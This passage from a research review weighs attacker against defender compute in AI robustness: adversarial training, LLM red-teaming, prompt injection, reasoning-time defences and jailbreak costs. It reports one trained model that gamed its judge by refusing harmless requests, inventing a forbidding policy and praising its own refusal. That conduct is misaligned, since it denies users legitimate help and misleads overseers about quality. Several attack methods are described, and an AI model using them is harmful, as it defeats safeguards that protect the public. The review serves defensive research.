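With a slope of 1, the attacker's success rate would stay at 2% if both sides doubled their compute. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size. Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.7. If the defender doubles its compute ten times, to 1,024 times the original amount, the attacker needs only 2⁷ = 128 times its original compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the attacker also uses 1,024 times as much, it has eight times what it needs. If the odds of success grow in proportion to compute, the success rate would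 rise to about 14%.

The same slope implies that a defender must use about 27 times as much compute to raise the attacker's compute tenfold, and roughly 19,000 times as much to raise it a thousandfold.

The slope does not show the initial gap between the two budgets. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on earlier results from the project, Gleave (2024) reported that the attacker's compute grew in proportion to the defender's, so doubling one required doubling the other. But the defender was using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker, and he called the balance "still very offense dominated". The slopes in the later paper are less favourable to the defender than proportional growth.

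The 2% threshold also affects the result. At that rate, an attacker who will take any exploit needs about 50 times the plotted compute, on average, to get one. An attacker who needs one particular email to pass the filter may have to search that input for much longer. The plot therefore shows the compute needed to start succeeding, which can be far less than the compute needed to succeed reliably.

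### Could a large enough model favour the defender?

On the same plot, the curves for larger Pythia models lie further up and to the left, so the attacker needs more compute relative to the defender. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

Larger models use more compute per step, which inflated some of the totals that Ehghaghi and colleagues reported, but this doesn't fully explain the shift. It also raises the compute for each step of the defender's own search, so it largely cancels out in the ratio. The ratio improves because larger models need fewer hardening rounds.

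*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses data released by Howe and colleagues to estimate how defence compute grows with model size. Canale registered the method before looking at any outcomes. The main analysis covers spam classifiers in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each size, it finds how much adversarial-training compute is needed to cut the success rate of a 128-step gradient attack to 10% or less without lowering ordinary accuracy by more than two percentage points.

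The adversarial training compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pretraining compute for Pythia grows in proportion to N, so adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for the other tasks were also below 1.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Extra defence compute for a model ten times larger |
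|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15–0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19–0.78 | 3.1 times |

The true exponents may be higher. Smaller models went through more rounds, with attacks that strengthened more slowly. This probably inflated the compute they needed and made compute appear to grow more slowly with model size. Canale also fitted the four smallest sizes alone because they shared a training schedule, but the resulting interval, −0.37 to 0.87, was too wide to show whether the true exponents are higher.

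The exponent also depends on how the defender trains. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers only on the random-token attack, the gradient attack's success rate never fell to 10% at any size, so Canale could not calculate an exponent. The lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%.

Canale's analysis keeps the attacker at 128 steps, so it shows how much compute a developer needs to withstand that attack, but not how quickly an attacker could respond by searching for longer. It still allows a rough estimate of the balance between the two. The FLOPs for 128 steps grow in proportion to model size N, while defence compute grows as N^0.60, so the ratio of attack to defence compute grows as N^0.40, a factor of 2.5 for each tenfold increase in model size. This supports the direction of the trend that Howe and colleagues hope will continue.

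For the largest model that Canale analysed, the defender's search takes roughly 300 times as much compute as an attack on one input. The defender runs five rounds of 200 attacks, which strengthen from 8 steps to 64 and total between 30,000 and 42,000 steps, while the attacker uses 128 steps on each input. If the ratio of attacker to defender compute kept growing as N^0.40, the two would be equal for a model about 1.5 million times larger, with some 4 quadrillion parameters. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but it suggests that a moderately larger model would not be enough to make them equal.

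However, equal spending on a single input is a harsh test for the defender, because only the attacker has to use more compute for each new input. After attacking about 300 inputs, the attacker has used as much compute as the defender. At a 10% success rate, that yields about 30 exploits. A spammer who wants a million messages to pass the filter would have to attack 10 million, using over 30,000 times the defender's compute. Reusable exploits would shrink the defender's advantage, but Howe and colleagues optimised a separate string for every input, so the experiment does not show how often one string works on many emails.

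The plot also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain and run a larger model. In Canale's analysis, adversarial training never took much more than 0.3% of pretraining compute, so a developer who enlarged a model only to make it robust would spend almost all of the compute on pretraining. Most developers build larger models for other reasons and would get the robustness as a by-product. Gleave points out that those larger models are also more valuable to exploit.

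For a model of any fixed size, a slope below 1 means that further adversarial training shifts the advantage toward the attacker if the attacker matches each increase in compute. The defender can offset this by moving to a larger model, but must keep increasing the model's size as the attacker's budget grows.

### When more investment should favour the defender

A theory from security studies predicts that the slope can change. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that as both sides invest more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later. They compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall gives little protection because invaders can go around it, so finishing the wall more than doubles the protection.

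They apply the same reasoning to software vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has V vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D. If both sides search at random and no new vulnerabilities appear, the attacker expects to be left with

A × (1 − D/V)

The attacker must therefore find V/(V − D) vulnerabilities to expect one that works. When D rises by 1%, this number rises by about D/(V − D) per cent, which corresponds to the slope on Howe and colleagues' plot. The table shows these values for a program with 100 vulnerabilities.

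| Found by the defender | Left for an attacker who finds as many | Attacker must find, to expect one that works | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 99 |

Until the defender has repaired half of the weaknesses, equal increases in compute on both sides leave the attacker with more working vulnerabilities. After that, they leave fewer, and the attacker's effort grows faster than the defender's. On this theory, a slope below 1 means the defender has repaired less than half of the weaknesses. If adversarial training were approaching complete coverage, the curves would bend upwards as the defender used more compute. Howe and colleagues summarise each model size with a straight trend line, which could hide a gradual bend.

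The theory may not fit learned verifiers well, because it requires a set of weaknesses small enough for the defender to work through. A string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible values. Nobody can check them all, so the defender depends on training against one exploit to make the verifier reject many others. This could make adversarial training far more efficient than repairing software faults one at a time. Adversarial training could also fail, because retraining a neural network may create new exploits, a possibility the simple model leaves out.

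Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that the defender benefits when the two sides tend to find the same weaknesses. Howe and colleagues' main comparison is close to the ideal case for the defender, because both sides use the gradient attack. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attacker inserted the string at a different point in the text.

### A more capable attacker

Attackers can also spend compute on a more capable model to write the attacks, or wait for someone else to release one. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much this helps. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would not refuse to take part, then tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with 29 different targets. In each of the four attack methods, one model writes prompts to persuade another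 to comply with a harmful request, much as a human tester would. The attacking model had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests.

Capability was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score, and more capable targets were harder to break. For a single target, success depended on the gap between the attacker's score and the target's, and it dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

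To calculate the gap, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score s to log[s/(1 − s)] and subtract the target's value from the attacker's. Their median curve across targets, which leaves out four models that fitted badly, is

log[p/(1 − p)] = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where p is the attack success rate. Suppose the target scores 80%. The formula gives a success rate of about 9% for an attacker that scores 62%, 31% for one that also scores 80%, and 65% for one that scores 90%.

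If both sides improve and the gap between them stays the same, the formula predicts no change in the success rate. But a model already in use does not improve, while attackers can switch to each new open model as it appears, without supplying the compute used to train it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

The curve is a correlation, so capability may not be what makes the targets robust. More capable models also tend to be newer and may have had better safety training. The four exceptions, all early Llama models from Meta, were far more robust than their scores predicted, so capability is not the only factor. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this robustness to unusually intensive safety training. The Llama 2 models among them are also known for refusing harmless requests, so part of their robustness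 may be over-caution. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to predict that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them. They assume that a human tester is equivalent to a model scoring 89.8%, which gives a success rate of about 11% against a target scoring 95%. The prediction also assumes that people persuade models in the same ways as the four automated attacks, but a human tester can reuse a trick discovered on one request in the next. Exam scores may also be a poor measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated most closely with the social-science parts of the exam, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

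### Training an attacker and a defender together

A model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it attacks after specialised training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. It specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page or email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used reinforcement learning at roughly the scale OpenAI uses for its main products. The attacker earned reward for valid exploits, while a varied group of defending models trained alongside it and earned reward for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks.

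In a set of test scenarios, the trained attacker succeeded far more often than GPT-5.5 with the same tools, and more often than human testers had. An estimate based on GPT-5.5's exam scores would have missed this difference. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that specialised training could produce such a jump in attack success, although the specialised attackers available to them often did poorly against newer targets.

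More compute helped both sides. In a separate experiment, an untrained attacker succeeded more often the more it queried the defending model. For the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its attack after each response did better than one that made independent attempts, especially when that number was large. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one.

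OpenAI has used earlier versions of this attacker to train its models since GPT-5.2. In a simulated exercise without the additional safeguards of a deployed product, GPT-Red succeeded less often against each newer model, and less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". They report the attacker's training compute only relative to OpenAI's other training runs, so we can't calculate a slope from their results to compare with those of Howe and colleagues.

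The same company pays for both sides here, so training the attacker is part of the defender's budget. An outside attacker with an ordinary model faces a defender already trained against a much stronger search. To match that search, the outsider would need the compute for a comparable training run or access to an attacking model that someone else had trained.

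## Does letting a model reason longer make it costlier to attack?

Longer reasoning makes many attacks harder when the model has a clear rule to apply, but helps little when the rule is vague. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can make it write more or fewer. Researchers call the compute spent on these steps inference-time compute, because the model uses it each time it runs.

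To train a model on attacks, a developer has to guess what kind will come, and the training often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it needs extra compute only once. Longer reasoning requires no such guess and often improves ordinary answers too, but it needs extra compute on every input.

### The o1 experiments

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks. They varied the amount of reasoning they requested and, separately, the attacker's effort.

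Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions telling it to output the word "COMPROMISED".

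The unit of attacker effort depended on the attack:

- **Prompt length.** The attacker fills the prompt with examples in which the attack has already worked, and pays in tokens.
- **Attempts.** A second language model rewrites the attack after each failure, up to 25 times.
- **Optimisation steps.** A white-box attack replaces words with "soft tokens", lists of numbers that it can adjust freely to produce the answer the attacker wants.
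- **Planted instructions.** The attacker repeats the instruction more often on the web page.

Zaremba and colleagues plot the model's reasoning compute on the horizontal axis and the attacker's effort on the vertical axis, with colour showing the attack's success rate. Each row shows how extra reasoning changes the success rate of an attack of fixed strength, and each column shows how extra effort changes it against a fixed amount of reasoning. If the boundary between high and low success slopes upwards, the attacker has to work harder when the model reasons longer. The steepness of that boundary would correspond to the slope that Howe and colleagues measured for adversarial training, but Zaremba and colleagues did not fit one.

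With the long prompts, the attack's success rate on the mathematics tasks tended to zero as the model reasoned longer, whatever the length of the prompt. With the planted instructions, it fell to zero in most settings. The decline was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, a model with very little reasoning often failed to do the multiplication, so the attack's success rate rose with a little more reasoning before falling with much more.

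The results for the other two attacks are less clear. When the size of the soft tokens was not limited, a modest number of them succeeded almost every time. When it was limited, more reasoning helped in nearly all tasks, though enough soft tokens still worked quite well at the highest level of reasoning tested. For the attack that rewrites its prompt, the horizontal axis shows the compute the model used over a whole series of attempts. A series ends at the first success, so series that fail last longer and use more compute, which may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

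Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

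The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. Each level had only 20 successes, so chance alone could produce differences of several attempts. The doubling is probably real, but the order of the middle levels is not meaningful. Doubling the number of attempts is a modest gain compared with an attack success rate that tends to zero.

### Why compute cannot rescue an unclear standard

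More reasoning did not protect the target model when an attacking language model rewrote requests for harmful information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, usually by removing the signs of bad intent. For example, it could turn a request for help with plagiarism into a question about how people plagiarised in the past. The target model answered that question with general information about copying and paraphrasing. An automated grader marked the answer as a violation, but Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in it.

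They compare the problem to a legal system in which the written policy is the law and the model is the judge. Extra time to think helps a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it does not help if the law has a loophole, because a careful judge will conclude that the loophole applies.

Suppose a safety classifier misapplies its policy on 10% of an attacker's attempts, and on another 5% the policy permits something the developer meant to forbid. An attacker with 25 independent attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.85²⁵, or 98%. If unlimited reasoning removes every misapplication, the attacker still succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, which only a better policy can reduce.

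Part of the failure on harmful requests therefore comes from the grader being stricter than the policy the model had learned. A developer who wants the stricter standard would still count these answers as exploits. The human testers also attacked content policies, but expert judges decided what counted as a violation in those tests, which may be why reasoning helped somewhat.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same division in 12 openly available reasoning models. The researchers made each model reason for a set number of tokens, cutting it off at the limit or making it continue if it began to stop early. When they raised the budget for QwQ-32B from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from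 about 60% to 80%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget.

Wu and colleagues told the models in the prompt to ignore other instructions and guard the secret, and these explicit rules seem to matter. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to settle.

Some harmful requests become easier to recognise when a model reasons longer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests requests whose harmful purpose appears only when the model combines pieces scattered through a long text. More reasoning made OpenAI's open gpt-oss models safer on these requests, especially in longer texts, though the gains diminished and unsafe answers remained. Compute can help in these cases because the standard is clear enough and the hard part is seeing that it applies.

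### Reasoning about a misread input

A clear rule is also useless if the attack has corrupted the model's reading of the input. With the most reasoning tested, the o1 model with vision still misclassified 39% of a set of attacked photographs, down from 46%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra inference-time compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. This hypothesis, called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), predicts that an adversarially trained model will gain more from further reasoning than a model without that training.

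The experiment used three related vision-language models with no, light and heavy adversarial training. A white-box attack changed an image's pixels to make the model name the wrong shape, colour or texture for an object. The defence was an instruction to trust a written description of the object over the image, followed by that description once or several times. Repetition is a crude substitute for reasoning, but like reasoning it makes the model process more tokens. The table gives the average number of optimisation steps the attack needed.

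| Adversarial training | Size of pixel changes | No instruction | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Large | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | Large | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | Large | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| None | Small | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | Small | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Heavy | Small | Not broken in 100 steps | Not broken in 100 steps | Not broken in 100 steps |

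Against large changes, the full defence multiplied the attacker's steps by 2.5 for the heavily trained model and by only 1.2 for the untrained one. For the lightly trained model, the defence increased the attacker's steps far more when the changes were small, and therefore closer to the attacks it was trained on. Both results fit the hypothesis.

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of compute itself. For the heavily trained model, adding the instruction and a single description doubled the steps, while repeating the description four more times added only another 24%. The description also gives the model the right answer, which a real defender would rarely have.

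In a test closer to normal use, McDonald and colleagues had each model classify 200 previously attacked photographs with and without a written chain of reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for the model with heavy adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% for the one with light training, and from 38% to 44.5% for the one with none. The untrained model's 6.5-point gain missed their threshold for statistical significance, but 200 images are too few to distinguish it from the lightly trained model's 9.5-point gain. A model with 90 billion parameters and no adversarial training improved only from 27% to 27.5%, so size did not substitute for that training.

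They also tried InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason. Generating thousands of reasoning tokens per image improved its accuracy substantially only after they had adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. When shown a photograph of a weevil, the adversarially trained model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and answered wrongly.

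However, some versions of InternVL trained with more weight on resisting attacks gained less from longer reasoning, perhaps because training had already secured most of the available improvement. Adversarial training and reasoning can therefore complement each other up to a point, after which they can substitute for each other.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini and made other attacks on it more successful, though o1-preview resisted it much better. A defender can watch for unusually short reasoning. An attack that makes the model waste its reasoning is harder to detect by length alone, because a long chain may be either careful or stuck in a loop. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than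 in the median case. This does not prove that the extra reasoning did harm, because hard inputs might cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

Each extra token of reasoning is also another chance for the model to write something harmful, such as a secret, so the risk accumulates as it does over repeated attempts. Wu and colleagues found that for one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning did not reveal a secret fell by roughly 60% as the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Hiding the reasoning from users prevents much of this, but it does not help if the model can use tools while it reasons, because the model may take an unsafe action before it gives a final answer. In a simulation of such tools, another model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

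### Mixed results on newer models

Later tests on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, do not show the consistent benefit seen with o1. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

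Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 has a more direct comparison. It gives the success rates of prompt injections with the model's "thinking" on and off, without additional safeguards. Attackers had refined their methods against the test scenarios or earlier models, and made 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use and 10 per scenario in browser use.

| Model | Coding, on / off | Computer use, on / off | Browser use, on / off |
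|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |

Thinking cut the attack success rate by more than half for Opus 4.8 in coding and for Sonnet 5 in computer use, but nearly doubled it for Opus 4.8 in browser use. The other differences are small. If attempts are independent, an attacker in the browser setting would need on average about three attempts per success with thinking and between five and six without. So a developer cannot assume that thinking will help in a new setting, even if it helped the same model elsewhere.

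The choice of model mattered more than thinking did. The success rate in coding was about 13 times lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8 with thinking on, and about 43 times lower with thinking off.

Reasoning models also yield to sustained conversational pressure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine of them over several turns. Most were significantly more consistent than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and conformity to the user accounted for half of the failures. Long reasoning also made the models overconfident, so a defence that relies on a model's confidence in its answer failed.

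### Judges that reason

When a learned verifier is used in training, the attacker is the model that learns from its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They trained both kinds to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model that served as the "gold standard", and then trained language models on the judges' scores.

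Every language model trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it, with the judge's score approaching the maximum while the gold-standard score fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

One small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, had achieved this apparent success by learning to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. All 100 of the answers the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The strategy fooled the gold-standard judge even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. It also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the model beat the baseline in creative writing about 90% of the time.

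More reasoning raised the number of training steps needed to fool the judge. The language models reached high scores sooner against a judge that reasoned for 43 tokens on average than against one that reasoned for 200. The strongest judge used 982 reasoning tokens, 23 times as many as the 43-token judge. Its agreement with the gold standard was 89, compared with 80 for the 43-token judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

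Reasoning alone was not enough, because judges that learned to reason without copying the gold standard's reasoning were exploited much like judges that did not reason at all. Copying may also explain why the later exploits worked so well against the gold standard, since a judge that imitates another's reasoning probably shares its weaknesses. The gold-standard score is then no longer an independent check, and a developer who relied on it would have mistaken a more general exploit for better answers.

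### The bill for every input

Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 chips to train each language model and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,840 chip-hours.

As an example with invented prices, suppose a deployed safety classifier checks 10 million inputs a day and reasons for 1,000 tokens on each, at $1 per million tokens. The reasoning costs $10,000 a day, and doubling its length adds another $10,000. An attacker who needs 100 attempts at one cent each pays $1 per exploit, and pays only while searching. The table shows how the doubling changes the attacker's cost, depending on how much harder it makes the search.

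| Effect of doubling the reasoning | Attacker's cost per exploit | New exploits a day at which the attacker's extra cost matches the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 14% more attempts | $1.14 | About 71,000 |
| Twice as many attempts | $2 | 10,000 |
| Ten times as many attempts | $10 | About 1,100 |

Results for QwQ-32B suggest that each doubling of the model's reasoning budget raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs by roughly 14%. When the budget grew 160-fold, or about 7.3 doublings, the model's failure rate against planted instructions fell from 65% to 25%. That is a factor of 2.6, and 2.6 to the power 1/7.3 is about 1.14. The estimate treats the failure rate as the chance that one attempt works, and a search that adapts to failures could give a different figure.

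If each attempt takes $10 of a human expert's time, the numbers in the last column fall by a factor of a thousand, to about 71, 10 and 1. If one exploit works for months, the attacker pays for the search once while the defender pays the extra $10,000 every day. Longer reasoning therefore defends better against attackers who need a new exploit for each input than against attackers who can reuse one.

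The defender can benefit without matching the attacker's spending. Paying $10,000 a day is worthwhile if it prevents more than $10,000 of harm a day, and better verdicts on honest inputs may offset part of the cost.

A defender can also save money by reasoning longer only where it is likely to help. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that reasoning does not improve every judgement by a language model, and proposes a router that decides which judgements get it, within a budget. If the classifier in the example doubled its reasoning on only 1% of inputs, the extra bill would fall from $10,000 a day to $100, plus the cost of the router. But the router is also a learned verifier, and an attacker who can make a harmful input look routine will face only the shorter reasoning.

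## What does it cost to break the safeguards of deployed AI systems?

Breaking the safeguards of a deployed AI system can take anywhere from no effort, when a ready-made jailbreak already works, to several hours of an expert's time. In some tests of the best-defended systems, nobody found a way in. A deployed system usually contains several verifiers. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and often adds classifiers that check what users send and what the model writes. Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, and they measure the effort in expert hours or dollars.

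At the low end of the range, the attacker doesn't have to search for a jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against the earlier model and more than seven hours against the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks were similarly effective, working on 98% and 89% of requests. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

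Its other comparisons show how uneven the protection is.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | Over ten times as long |
| Other misuse and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

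In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that covers the same tests, the head of the institute's red team says safeguards are harder to break for some kinds of misuse than for others because companies chose to invest in blocking a narrow set of requests.

General capability predicts robustness poorly. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with the share of attacks they resisted in a public competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues had found a clearer link when language models did the attacking. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Its comparison uses success rates, so it doesn't show directly whether experts need longer to break a more capable model.

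The fortyfold increase rests on a single time for each model, and the time to a first success depends heavily on luck. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of the search, an observed ratio of 42 to 1 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. The kind of attack each model required is better evidence of a real improvement. A publicly known weakness was enough against the first model, while the second required a new attack, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer than seven hours to develop. The pair is also an example, not an average, and the institute says that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the system and the kind of misuse.

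Expert hours also exclude automated work. When one chatbot refused a request, the institute's testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An attacker without such software would have to write it or spend more time on the attack.

### Dollars per jailbreak

To estimate the cost of a random search, Timm and colleagues made 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by randomly combining techniques from their pool of 67, then ran them against four companies' leading models in July 2026. They also ran 500 combinations that an expert had chosen from the same pool.

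| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak if it is universal in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The whole random search therefore cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

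The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology against any of the four models, so FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better protected in biology. When the researchers sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, the two systems blocked 81% to 100% of the biological requests and none of the cyber requests before the model began to answer.

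An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues made a second estimate, for someone who tries random candidates one at a time and stops at the first reliable one. It includes their correction for near-duplicates as a redundancy factor:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

If a candidate survives the eight-request screen, the attacker tests it on 95 more requests. The total of 103 is enough to distinguish a method that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time, with conventional error rates. If 5% of candidates survive, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate. With an invented price of 10 cents per attempt, one success in 50 candidates and no redundancy, the attacker pays $0.10 × 12.75 × 50, or about $64.

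The researchers calculate the redundancy factor by comparing the techniques in each pair of candidates, giving more weight to candidates that are likely to succeed. The overlap between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. If ten equally good candidates all overlap by the same fraction r, the effective number of distinct successes is 10/(1 + 9r). This is 10 if they share no techniques, 1 if they are identical and about 1.8 if r is 0.5. When r is 0.5, the redundancy factor is 10/1.8, or about 5.5, and the estimated cost is multiplied by that amount.

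This correction seems wrong for the attacker in the estimate. Someone who draws candidates at random will succeed just as quickly whether the working jailbreaks are similar or different, because only their share of the pool matters. Redundancy matters more to a defender, who may be able to block many similar jailbreaks with one fix.

The second method gives a cost of $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Which domain looks weakest can depend on the method. A cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 by the simple average, the lowest of any domain, but $206 by the second method, the highest of the four domains in which the search succeeded. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates.

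The dollar figures also depend on how certain the attacker wants to be. When Timm and colleagues varied the precision of the final test, its size ranged from 21 to 441 requests, and the cost changed roughly in proportion. Requiring a universal jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests lowered the estimate, because a higher rate takes fewer requests to confirm. A measure of difficulty should not fall when the target becomes harder to reach. The ranking of the four models stayed the same in all these checks, so the figures are more reliable for comparing the models than as prices.

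### A lower bound when nothing is found

If a fraction r of possible candidates are universal jailbreaks, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 3 in 1,000 candidates would work. An attacker who picks candidates at random would then need to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying that by the cost of testing each one gives a lower bound on the average cost of success. Timm and colleagues put this bound at about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain.

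This bound depends on the tester's effort as well as the model's strength. If the tester had tried 10,000 candidates without success, the bound would be ten times higher for the same model. It also applies only to the average cost. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 candidates, at about a tenth of the average cost, so Timm and colleagues overstate this when they say that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200.

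The $14,200 figure may be too high. The paper gives it both for an attacker who tests every candidate on 103 requests and for one who drops failing candidates after eight requests. If $14,200 is right for the first attacker and almost no candidate survives the first eight requests, the paper's formula gives a bound of about $1,100 for the second, roughly a thirteenth of the cost.

A search can also find nothing because the judge misses real successes. Compared with human labels, the automated judges wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score the required 75%. In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses must have been somewhat uneven, because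 ten of the expert's candidates passed in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks for biology is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in the other domains.

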